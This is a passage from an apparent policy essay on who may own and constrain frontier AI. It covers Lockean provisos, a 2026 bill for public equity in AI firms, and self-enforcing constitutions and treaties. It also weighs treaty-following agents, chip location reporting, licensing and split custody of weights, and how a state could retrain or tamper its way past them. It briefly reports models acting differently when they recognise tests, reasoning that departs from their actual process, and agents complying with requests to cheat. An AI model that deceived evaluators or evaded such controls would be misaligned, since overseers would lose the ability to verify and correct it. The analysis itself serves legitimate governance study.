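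Nozick keeps a version of Locke's "enough, and as good", which he calls the Lockean proviso. Someone who takes an unowned thing does not gain a full property right to it if people who can no longer use it are left worse off, unless he compensates them. So nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. The same limit applies to someone who buys up every water hole one by one, and to an owner whose water hole is the only one that hasn't dried up, even though he is blameless. Nozick insists that the owner's right never included charging thirsty people whatever they would pay, so the limit is not an emergency exception to that right.

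Other cases favour the owner. A medical researcher makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can buy, and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Nozick finds no violation, because patients are no worse off than if the researcher had done nothing. He says the same of someone who buys the researcher's entire supply. In a footnote, he adds that the desert case would be different if the last water hole had survived because its owner took special precautions.

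The verdicts depend on what "worse off" is compared with. Nozick asked, "Lockean appropriation makes people no worse off than they would be how?" (quoted on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian). His baseline is so low compared with life in a productive economy that he expects violations only in catastrophes. He believes a free market will not produce violations.

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier sets a more definite baseline in *Morals by Agreement* (1986): nobody may better his own position by making another person worse off than that person would have been in his absence. The rule covers all kinds of dealings, and people must respect it before they start bargaining. Gauthier illustrates the need for it with masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off without the whips and guards. Once free, however, the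 former slaves have no reason to keep a bargain they accepted only because of the whips. This directly challenges Buchanan, whose contract can build on whatever the strong have seized.

In Gauthier's theory, the state may collect contributions to joint projects and tax economic rent, which is income above what is needed to get someone to supply a good. His example is the ice hockey star Wayne Gretzky, who would have played for much less than his rare talent could earn him. Gauthier says Gretzky has a right to decide whether to play, but denies that this includes a right to all of the rent. A company's extra profit from being the only supplier of a frontier model would be a similar kind of rent.

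### A company with the only frontier model

Nozick wrote about water and medicine, so applying his case to AI is an illustration. Suppose one company has the only frontier model and charges whatever hospitals, grid operators and governments will pay. The company resembles the owner of the water hole only if its customers have no adequate substitute. At the end of 2026, customers can in fact choose among several competing models, some of them open.

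Even a true monopoly would not violate Nozick's proviso unless it left customers worse off than if the company had never acquired what it holds. Missing out on a benefit does not count as being worse off. A trained model looks much more like Nozick's drug than his water hole, because the company made it and the text it learned from is still there for others to read. Chips are manufactured too, so on Nozick's reasoning a company could buy the whole supply from the maker without violating the proviso.

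Gauthier's baseline is less favourable to a company that buys all the advanced chips. In an invented example, a hospital group searches for new drugs on rented chips at a cost of $50 million. Once such a company has bought the chips, the group must either return to laboratory methods, which cost $80 million, or use the company's model, which costs $35 million plus a fee. The group will pay a fee of up to $45 million to avoid going back to the laboratory. But the search would have cost $50 million without the company, so any fee above $15 million leaves the group worse off. It could have refused such a fee and rented chips if the company had not bought them all.

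Nozick's water hole example fits frontier models best where something stops others from building their own. He argues that a patent must not bar people who invent the same thing independently, and suggests limiting its length to roughly the time others would have needed. If rivals would have matched a model within four months, a legal monopoly on it should last about four months. A treaty or statute that froze training could accidentally create this problem if it let one company keep an existing frontier model and forbade everyone else to train an equal one. The company could hardly credit its own precautions for being the only holder, because the law would have prevented others from building alternatives.

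In each of these cases, the proviso limits the price and the owner's right to refuse customers, or requires compensation, much as a regulator does with a monopoly water company. It does not transfer the model to the state. It would also bind a government that seized the only model, because that government would then be in the same position as the owner of the water hole.

### The 2026 argument over public ownership

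US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and owners of large AI data centres. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund 50% of its equity. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. If the company issued more shares later, it would owe the fund an equal number.

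The shares would carry votes. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, would use them to choose directors and to pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even at the shareholders' expense. If a proposal needs a majority, half the votes is enough to block it but not to pass it alone. The state would gain substantial control as well as ownership. Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the first annual payment could exceed $1,000 a person.

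The bill's findings call AI "a public resource" that gets its value from humanity's books, songs, computer code and conversations. This relies on Locke's premise that whoever takes from a common stock owes something to the other commoners. But Locke allows taking that leaves "enough, and as good" for others, and training on a book leaves the book for everyone else. His section 35 supports the bill better. It discusses English common land, which nobody could fence off without the other commoners' consent because the law had kept it common. However, no law has kept the world's writing common, and much of it is under copyright.

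According to the bill's next finding, a few "oligarchs" have "essentially stolen" the work of hundreds of millions of people. If so, the companies owe compensation to the people who created that work. Many of them are not American, yet the bill would pay the American public. Rawls's argument is a firmer basis for the bill because it does not depend on theft. It requires only that public ownership would do more for the worst off than the alternatives, but the findings do not establish this empirical claim.

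The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would pay the owners nothing. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in private hands, calls its ownership "a sovereignty question", and proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. His view that the people's claim comes before the owners' is close to Rousseau's, though Rousseau would insist on a general law. His claim that AI is a weapon is closer to Buchanan's disarmament agreement, but disarmament could be achieved by deleting the weights, so it does not explain why the government should have them. Giving them to the government also raises a concern of Locke's, who thought that a person at the mercy of one man commanding 100,000 was much worse off than one facing 100,000 separate men. Ackerman's refusal to compensate also conflicts with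 Nozick, who thinks that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety owe something to those disadvantaged by the ban.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both full nationalisation and partial stakes. He argues that officials would favour some firms over others, that companies would compete for political favour, and that governments would influence what AI systems tell people. He points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Like Brennan and Buchanan, he assumes that a government will use whatever power it gets, and so would withhold the power in advance. But he recommends broad-based taxes instead, whereas Brennan and Buchanan would deny a grasping government a broad tax base.

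His case is persuasive while several companies compete. It would be weaker if there were a single holder, and even Nozick's proviso might then restrict the owner. Refusing public ownership also doesn't keep politics out, since the government didn't need shares in Anthropic to impose the export controls of June 2026.

Donald Trump has discussed a different approach, in which companies would voluntarily give the government shares. That sounds like Buchanan's politics by exchange. By Gauthier's standard, however, the exchange would be fair only if the government had not first threatened to make the companies worse off, and a government with power over exports and contracts can make that threat without stating it.

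Public shareholding also gives the state a reason to be lenient with the companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government an incentive to help the company grow. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public stakes entangle the public interest with corporate profit, though it does not reject them outright. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this entanglement by forbidding bailouts from the fund and letting the public's directors put safety before profit. But it sets the fund's annual payout at 5% of its market value, less running costs, so a safety rule that halved the companies' share prices would roughly halve the public's payments.

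## The case that constitutions and treaties can hold without an outside enforcer

Social contract theories cover what a state may take in more detail than who would stop it from taking more. Economists, political scientists and lawyers who study institutions have tried to answer the second question. They accept the sceptics' point that nobody stands above a sovereign, but argue that a ruler may still keep to a limit if breaking it would lose him the cooperation of people he needs. A limit that holds in this way, without a higher authority to compel the ruler, is self-enforcing.

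### Hume on opinion

David Hume's *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) asks why a few people can govern many so easily. Hume concludes that they rule by opinion, because the many are stronger and the few cannot rule by force alone. A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Fear cannot be the foundation of government either, because people fear a tyrant only if they think others will obey him.

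Hampton's argument about soldiers and jailers is a modern version of this. In Hume's account, some of the opinions concern interest, meaning that people think they benefit from having a government and would do no better under any other they could easily get. Others concern who has a right to rule and who has a right to which property. A written limit can affect opinions about right. It can give a soldier grounds to think that the ruler had no right to give an order, and that the soldier next to him thinks so too, though it cannot stop him from obeying. Hume believed that age does more than anything else to make people accept a government as rightful, which would put a newly written limit at a disadvantage.

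### Why a ruler can wrong one group at a time

Opinion restrains a ruler only if enough people act on it together. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) modeled why they often don't. A ruler faces two groups of citizens and can survive opposition from one but not both. He decides whether to take something from a group, and each group then decides whether to resist.

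The numbers in the table are invented. The ruler tries to take 3 from A. Each group that resists loses 1 by doing so, and if both resist, the seizure fails and the ruler loses office.

| What happens | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempted seizure | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Seizure, neither resists | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Seizure, only A resists | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Seizure, only B resists | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Seizure, both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

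B does better by not resisting, whatever A does, because B would lose 1 by resisting and the property belongs to A. A can predict this and would only lose more by resisting alone, so A gives in and the ruler ends up with 5 instead of 2.

The outcome can change if the same three parties expect to deal with one another for years. If B stands by now, A has no reason to help when the ruler targets B. B must therefore weigh a loss of 1 from resisting today against a possible loss of 3 later, and it should resist if it thinks its chance of being next is above one in three. Once the ruler expects both groups to resist, he leaves A alone and nobody loses anything.

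But repetition can also sustain the bad outcome. The ruler can take 3 from A and give 1 of it to B, which leaves him with 4 and B with 9, and their alliance at A's expense may last a long time. Weingast treats policing rights as a coordination problem that citizens struggle to solve by themselves because their positions differ. They may not even agree on what counts as a wrong. A constitution helps by listing in advance the acts that each group will treat as an attack on both. Madison was right that the text adds no force of its own, but it lets B know when to act and expect A to do the same.

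Enforcement without an outside enforcer depends on a breach that everyone can see. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006), citizens can unseat a ruler only if enough of them rebel, but each observes the government's performance privately, for instance through his own standard of living. Someone who is doing badly cannot tell whether his neighbours are too. But when an election is cancelled, everyone learns of it at once and knows that the others have. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) gives a similar role to institutions that publicly classify conduct as lawful or unlawful and leave much of the punishing to ordinary people. This partly answers Hobbes's regress, since a judge who only has to announce a breach need not be stronger than the ruler.

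Rival AI companies are a hard case for the model. If a government seized one company's AI models, its competitors would gain its customers, so standing by would leave them with more than 8 even if the government gave them nothing. They would have a selfish reason to resist only if they expected to be next.

### England after 1688

The best-known historical case for self-enforcing limits is England after the Glorious Revolution, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) starts with how badly earlier kings had treated their lenders. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the year's interest but refused to return the principal, then paid no interest for several years while demanding that the lenders renew the loan. They got their money back in 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payments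 on more than £1 million of debt.

Events in the 1680s followed much the same pattern as Weingast's table. The Crown issued boroughs new charters that shut out the opposition Whigs, and only one of the 104 members those boroughs then sent to Parliament was a Whig. Between 1686 and 1688 James II turned on his own supporters as well, and they joined the Whigs to remove him.

Under the new settlement, only Parliament could raise new taxes. It could also veto and audit the Crown's spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast give two reasons why the Crown complied. The English had dethroned two kings within forty years, so the threat to do it again was believable. Parliament also gave William enough tax revenue to fight France, which removed the main motive for seizing property. In the compliance condition, the threat raised L and the revenue lowered G.

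North and Weingast argue that Parliament didn't take over the king's bad habits because any favour at public expense now needed the agreement of the Crown, Parliament and the courts. The machinery earlier kings had used to override property rights had also been gone since 1641, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding it. Lenders gained a body of their own in 1694, when the subscribers to a new government loan formed the Bank of England. If the government had stopped paying interest on its old loans, the Bank would have had to stop payments too, and the government would have had trouble using the money it was still borrowing.

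North and Weingast's main evidence is what happened to government borrowing.

| Year | Government debt | Interest rate on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6–30%, short-term only |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1740 | £47.4 million | 3% (1739) |

In nine years the government's debt rose from 2–3% of national output to about 40%. The government paid 14% on its long-term loan of 1693, but lenders were soon supplying far more money at much lower rates, as one would expect if they had come to trust it.

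Later research has weakened this evidence. If private property in general had become safer, as North and Weingast claimed, investors should have accepted lower returns on it. The economic historian Gregory Clark found in 1996 no significant effect on the return on capital, as Sussman reports in *Financial Developments in London*. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, by Sussman and Yafeh (2006), shows that the government's own interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades, partly because of wars. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, which an English constitution can hardly explain, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. The growth in the amount of debt is harder to dismiss,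 but Parliament had set aside particular taxes to pay the interest, which might have reassured lenders under other constitutions too.

The political scientist David Stasavage argues that the effect of vetoes depends on who holds them. Landowners dominated Parliament and paid much of the tax that funded the lenders' interest, so they could have gained from a default. Lenders were safe mainly while the Whigs, the party many of them were allied with, were in power. On this account, a constitution with many vetoes protects an AI company only if somebody with a veto wants to protect it. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* also considers whether the settlement only wrote down changes that had already happened.

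North and Weingast acknowledge that the Crown nearly won. They think a standing army under the king's control could have put England on the path of France and Spain. James II did have a standing army, but several of its senior officers deserted him when William landed with a Dutch army. The desertions support Hume's point about the guards. The Dutch army complicates the institutionalists' case, because a foreign force helped create a settlement that afterwards enforced itself.

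### Rights with an organisation behind them

Measuring how often such limits hold requires evidence from more than one country. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested six political rights. Their data cover 186 countries, according to a summary by PoliSciData. They compared organisational rights, such as the rights to unionise and form political parties, with individual rights.

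Countries that adopt a right differ from those that don't, so Chilton and Versteeg used each country's record of adopting constitutional rights to estimate how inclined it was to adopt them. They then compared similarly inclined countries with and without a given right in their constitutions. The organisational rights were associated with better protection in practice, but the individual rights were not.

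Weingast's model suggests that this is because a union's members have already solved part of the coordination problem. They have leaders who can identify a breach and a way to act on it together. Independent courts may not be necessary. *Our theory on how rights matter in a nutshell* describes leaders such as Vladimir Putin and Viktor Orbán, whose constitutions combine sweeping executive powers with liberal bills of rights. These leaders rely on the constitution for their own powers and want to appear to follow it, so a well-organised group can embarrass them by pointing to the rights it also contains.

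Matching countries by how much they favour rights does not account for the strength of their unions. Strong unions may get the right to unionise written into the constitution, but they would have defended themselves without it. The finding is more encouraging for AI limits that protect companies than for those that protect the public, because most of the people whom a government might watch with a seized model are not organised, and many would never learn that they had been watched.

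### Constitutions and treaties have the same problem

Goldsmith and Levinson's comparison of constitutional and international law, which seemed to support the sceptics, can also be used against them. It covers uncertainty about what the rules mean as well as the lack of an enforcer. International law has no central legislature or hierarchy of courts to settle that uncertainty, but Americans have also disagreed for generations about what parts of their Constitution mean.

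Constitutions restrain some governments some of the time without an outside enforcer. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his White House conversations. The judges could not have seized the tapes themselves, but Nixon gave them up because Congress would very probably have removed him if he had refused. If a constitution can work without an outside enforcer, the lack of a world government does not by itself show that a treaty can't.

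Goldsmith and Levinson conclude that the more important division is between public law, which governs states, and ordinary domestic law, which a state applies to everyone else. The same training compute threshold can be ordinary law for Anthropic, which an American regulator can fine, and public law for the US armed forces. Levinson's *Law for Leviathan* (2024) develops the comparison at book length. He and Goldsmith have also discussed how the balance of power between states resembles Madison's plan for the branches of government.

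The comparison with constitutions probably makes treaties look stronger than they are. A constitution operates among thousands of officials who work together and share a test of what counts as law, whereas states have no common civil service and only a few of them would matter in a treaty on frontier AI. The legal philosopher Dennis Patterson raised a different objection in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. He argued that game theory may explain why states comply with international law but not what authority that law has. Predicting a holder's behaviour requires only the explanation of compliance, but if Hume is right about opinions of right, that explanation includes people's beliefs about authority.

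### Why politicians defend rules that get in their way

Madison's remedy for weak written limits was to divide power among institutions, but that division also works only if politicians respect it. A president with a majority in Congress could ignore the courts or fill them with allies. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why politicians so often leave such institutions alone. Lawyers like to compare a constitution to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, and Levinson asks what does the binding in politics. The paper's example is a popular president who accepts constitutional limits on a war effort that he and most of the country support.

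Levinson looks to politicians' own interests to explain why constitutions can hold without an outside enforcer. Politicians need some settled way to make decisions, and a fight over the rules can leave them worse off than losing a vote under those rules. A party in power also expects to lose power one day and will then want the protection the rules give the losing side. Over time, people also build careers, companies and campaigns around an institution, and they would lose something if it disappeared.

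Suppose that Congress created an inspectorate for large training runs. A president could easily abolish it in its first year. After ten years, developers would have built their data centres to suit its inspections, insurers would ask for its certificates, and foreign governments would rely on its reports before approving chip sales. Even developers who had opposed the inspectorate might then defend it, because they would lose more from abolishing it than from complying with it. A limit could plausibly become strong this way, but the process takes years, and according to PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, most new constitutions fail and the median democracy lasts sixteen years.

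Josh Chafetz, a law professor, replied that Levinson had left out political morality. Some people follow constitutional rules because they think they have a duty to abide by the community's decisions, an idea Chafetz traces to Aristotle. This motive is hard to separate from self-interest in any given case, but it could matter a great deal where self-interest gives people the least reason to comply, as when one engineer must decide whether to copy a file for an official who promises that nobody will find out.

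### Do states keep treaties, or only easy ones?

*On Compliance* (1993), by the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, makes the optimistic case for treaties. They argue that nobody can measure how far states comply with international agreements in general, so "states usually comply" and "states comply when it suits them" are both working assumptions. They find the first more useful. States negotiate treaties to fit their interests, and officials find it easier to follow an agreed rule than to decide each time whether to break it. Many officials also feel that they ought to keep their government's word.

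On this view, most breaches are not calculated. The treaty's text may be vague, or a poor country may lack the money or staff to do what it promised. Chayes and Chayes therefore favour reporting, review and technical help over sanctions. If a treaty required governments to register every large data centre and one government missed several because its energy ministry kept poor records, sending experts would help more than imposing a trade embargo.

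Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties, and with little enforcement. They argue that this doesn't show enforcement is unnecessary, because states choose which treaties to write and often agree to little more than they would have done anyway. Members would comply perfectly with a treaty that banned training runs a thousand times larger than any they had planned, even without monitoring, because G in the compliance condition would be zero. If the treaty instead banned a run that one member badly wanted, that member's compliance would depend on detection and punishment.

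Downs and his colleagues argue that treaties need stronger enforcement the more they require governments to change their behavior, which they call a treaty's depth. Downs later reported a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of multilateral environmental agreements. This shows that governments tend to add enforcement when they promise bigger changes, but not that the enforcement worked.

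For frontier AI, Downs and his colleagues have the better argument, since a treaty would be worthwhile mainly if it stopped a state from doing something it badly wanted to do. The record of arms control, where states can gain by cheating, is therefore a better guide than the record of treaties in general. But their argument doesn't require the outside enforcer that Hobbes thought necessary, because the other parties can punish a cheat by withdrawing their own cooperation. Chayes and Chayes's reviews would help them tell a cheat from a government that keeps poor records.

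### What a self-enforcing limit needs

All of these mechanisms require several centres of power that can each hurt the holder and that the holder cannot dismiss or buy off. Having many institutions is not enough if they depend on the holder. England still had a Parliament in the mid-1680s, but the king had chosen much of its membership. An AI company's board would have a similar problem if the chief executive appointed all the directors, as would a group of allied states that all bought their chips from the state they were supposed to restrain.

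They also have to recognise a breach and expect one another to recognise it. A breach is much easier to dispute under a rule against "misusing" a model than under a rule against entering a data centre without a court order, and that kind of dispute keeps B from acting. A training compute threshold is clear on paper, but outsiders may not see a holder cross it, and the secret copying of weights is even harder to detect.

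Finally, the holder has to depend on the people who would respond to a breach. North and Weingast note that medieval kings mostly honoured their debts but often reneged once they found a second, more plentiful source of money. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. A ruler fighting a war for survival may also renege on debts to lenders he will need again, because he cares less about next year's loan. Governments now rely on AI companies' researchers, and AI companies rely on chipmakers and investors, so each of these groups has something to withhold as long as the holder has no substitute for it.

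## The case for building limits into chips and AI models

According to Hampton, officials can stop a ruler by refusing his orders, but AI agents may soon do much of their work. An AI agent is a system that carries out computer tasks on its own, such as searching files, writing programs or sending messages. A government that replaces clerks and analysts with agents has fewer people who can refuse. Some authors would therefore train the agents to refuse unlawful orders. Others would build limits into the chips, or split a model's weights among several parties so that none can run it alone.

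### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law. Developers would train in a general disposition to obey the law rather than program in each statute, and the agent would work out which rules apply. The law would place duties on the agent without making it a legal person, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) regards as the proposal's central innovation. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before a government gives agents official power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed to break it.

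*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to international law and warns of AI agents that are loyal but lawless, which it calls "henchmen". A human official may find an order repugnant, leak it to a newspaper, or worry about prison or his career once another party is in power. An AI henchman has none of these reasons to hesitate. The paper cites experiments in which machines went along with people's requests to cheat for them much more often than humans did.

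A law-following agent limits a state only as far as the state's own law does. If the state repealed a law, the agent would carry out orders it had previously refused because of that law. No government can rewrite a treaty alone, although it can often withdraw from one.

### How a treaty-following agent decides

A treaty-following agent would obey the government that deploys it, except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. Suppose a treaty forbids agents to attack another party's electricity grid, and an official tells an agent to find out whether it can get into a foreign electricity company's network. The agent checks both the goal and its planned steps for anything the treaty might forbid. It finds the clause on electricity grids and considers whether breaking in without causing damage counts as an "attack". If the text doesn't settle this, the agent consults other international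 law or the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty.

The agent then estimates how likely the act is to be a breach and compares that with the legal risk the treaty allows. If, for example, the estimate is 30% and the treaty allows 5%, the agent refuses and can suggest a lawful alternative. Current models could do this in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. A full analysis before every step would take a lot of computation, so an agent might reserve it for doubtful cases or reuse the reasoning of agents that had faced the same question.

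*Treaty-Following AI* describes two main benefits for governments of AI agents that reliably follow treaties. First, such agents would reduce the need to inspect how a state uses them. Inspectors may learn military secrets, a problem that has undermined arms-control deals before. Second, the agents could make it easier to believe a leading AI country's promise to share the benefits later. Weaker countries now have good reason to doubt such a promise, because nobody could enforce it once the leader was far ahead.

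### Who interprets the treaty

In daily use, the agent itself interprets the treaty. It could apply the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts these rules as customary law. The agent's reading would guide only its own conduct and not bind other states. The parties could also write special rules of interpretation and create a tribunal. *Treaty-Following AI* calls for independent human experts to have the final say.

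An agent trained to please its government may favour readings that suit that government. Its written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law, which consists of what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The models described the correct method for identifying a custom and gave plausible answers, but further questioning showed that they had done a general literature search, which included reports by non-profit groups, instead of looking for evidence of what states do. In the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, anonymous AI-written submissions earned average to superior scores, but the judges found their substantive analysis weak.

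Models have improved since these tests, but better legal reasoning would not remove the bias and might make a strained reading harder to spot. *Treaty-Following AI* replies that the parties could test agents on many cases until everyone accepts the results. People already assess judges largely by their consistency, since nobody can read a judge's mind. Such testing is a reasonable answer for ordinary disputes, but the paper acknowledges that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. It considers the agents available at the time of writing too unreliable for the scheme and relies on further research to fix this.

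### Whose act it is when an agent breaks the treaty

States are responsible for the acts of their organs and of anyone acting on their instructions or under their control, according to articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The commission's commentary adds that an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Some lawyers conclude that a machine's acts cannot count. *Treaty-Following AI* replies that people deploy and instruct an AI agent, which is enough human involvement. It would attribute the agent's acts to the state that supplies its computing power and can stop it at any moment. It advises against making agents legal persons under international law, since that would separate them from the governments whose promises they are supposed to secure.

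A sophisticated agent might conclude that it is free to ignore the treaty because it is neither a party nor legally part of a state that is. The parties could prevent this with a clause that names the models covered and attributes their acts to the state. Other states would then know whom to hold responsible.

### Confirming which model a state is running

Other states need to know that the model in use is the one they tested. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests publishing the agents' standing instructions, but notes that this leaves open whether the agents in service have them. A cryptographic hash, which is a short number computed from a file, could help because altering even one weight changes the hash. The parties could record the hash of the agreed model, and a secure chip could report the hash of whatever model it was running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025)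 describes devices that could confirm that all their past use complied with a set of rules without revealing anything else about that use.

Reports from chips cover only the chips that send them. A government could use different agents on other machines, or pass the forbidden task to a department outside the treaty, a loophole that *Treaty-Following AI* itself raises. Finding undeclared chips would take inspection and compute accounting.

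A government with a copy of the weights can also retrain the model. Agents trained to refuse therefore do not fully replace the officials in Hampton's argument. A ruler has to persuade or dismiss thousands of officials separately, and the effort may become public, but with a small technical team he can replace every copy of a model at once. He may even regard the training as a defect in the product; a 2026 ruling treated trained-in restrictions as a supply-chain risk. Treaty-following training looks more useful against accidents and rogue subordinates than against a government that has decided to break the treaty.

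### Chips that report where they are

A chip can help show its location by answering a signal from a server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre and has to go there and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. Tim Fist, a former engineer, told Reuters that the method would identify the country a chip is in, according to TechSpot. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats protecting this key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make another chip pass for the original.

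Location reporting is the only one of these hardware limits in commercial use at the end of 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May. A program on the customer's servers reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing, known as "neoclouds", but gave no starting date (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. Nvidia says that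 the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the world's total.

The US Congress may soon make tracking compulsory. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the Chip Security Act cleared the last obstacle to its inclusion in the annual defence bill, though it was not yet law. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), companies could also comply through inspections or sworn statements, and the act would not allow anyone to switch off a diverted chip.

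The chip industry's trade association had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who used to design chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put it in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says prototypes of location verification already run on H100 chips. Nvidia's own product now makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible when the customer cooperates, but it is weaker evidence about customers who don't, because they have the server and the chips in their own buildings.

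### Chips that need permission to run

Offline licensing would let an outside party stop a chip as well as locate it. The chip checks that the right authority has signed a digital licence for a fixed amount of use, and stops when that amount runs out. It does not need a permanent internet connection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a milder form, in which the verifier can see what the chip is doing but cannot block it.

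Operating licences for chips are still a proposal. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, and he now plans a bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. The draft Chip Security Act avoided compulsory kill switches and left measures such as slowing chips down to a later study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

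*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also proposes binding commitments, which come closer to a constitution. An owner voluntarily puts its chips under a rule that it cannot remove for a set period, and others can check that the rule is in force. A company could, for example, commit for two years to no training runs above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a device of this kind, fitted next to existing chips to report their location, would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. A project begun when the paper appeared in June 2025 would finish between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Someone would also have to find all the existing chips. New chips are easier to control because so few factories can make them.

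A holder who physically possesses the hardware has plenty of time and privacy to tamper with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that on-chip verification faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" and that improving this security appears difficult. This is a serious weakness when the holder is a state, which can spend far more on defeating the security than a smuggler can.

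Whom the limit can bind also depends on who holds the signing keys. If Nvidia holds them, the scheme can restrain a cloud company in Malaysia but not the US government, which can give Nvidia orders. Fleet Intelligence is similarly one-sided, since its reports serve American export inspections and the new requirement applies only to foreign companies. China could leave the mechanism out of chips that Huawei designs. For hardware to bind both governments, neither could control the keys alone, and each would need to check the other's chips before installation.

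### Splitting control of the weights

Shared custody would apply the same principle to a model by requiring several parties to consent before it can run. The developer encrypts the weights and divides the key among the parties. Suppose there are two parties and the key is the number 7. The developer picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. One party receives the point (1, 10) and the other receives (2, 13). Many lines pass through either point, so neither party can work out the key alone. Together, they can draw the line and find its value at x = 0, which is 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. With curves instead of lines, the developer can require more parties to agree, such as any three of five.

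To use the model, however, a chip has to work with the decrypted weights. If the parties put the key together on an ordinary computer, its owner can keep a copy and then run the model alone. They would have to do it inside a secure chip that releases neither the key nor the weights, so shared custody depends on the same unsolved hardware problem. The parties could instead divide the network itself. Country A would run the first half of the calculation and send the intermediate numbers to country B, which would run the rest. Each could then stop the model by withdrawing, without having to trust the other's chips. But the model would be slower, and either country might eventually train a replacement for the missing half.

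The technology for dividing keys is mature, but sharing a frontier model between rival states is still a proposal. The nearest precedent is probably the Thor nuclear missile, which Britain hosted between 1959 and 1963. British crews operated the missiles, American officers had custody of the warheads, and a launch needed a key from each. The two countries were allies, and neither could quickly build a substitute for the other's part.

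### What stops the holder building an unrestricted model

A technical limit can be useful even if a determined holder could get round it. The company in the earlier example gained $4 billion from a secret training run and faced an expected loss of $3 billion. If overcoming the safeguard cost $1.5 billion, the company's gain would fall to $2.5 billion, less than its expected loss, and it would comply. The government gained $4 billion and lost only $1 billion, so the safeguard would have to cost it more than $3 billion to deter it. A government that wants to use a model in a crisis may care more about delay than money.

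Limits attached to one model do not stop the holder from using another. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a government locked out of a shared model could download an unrestricted one that is only slightly worse. It would gain little by breaking the lock, but the lock would also provide little protection. Limits in chips are broader because every model needs chips. They would also apply to a newly trained or downloaded model, provided that the holder has no large supply of unrestricted chips.

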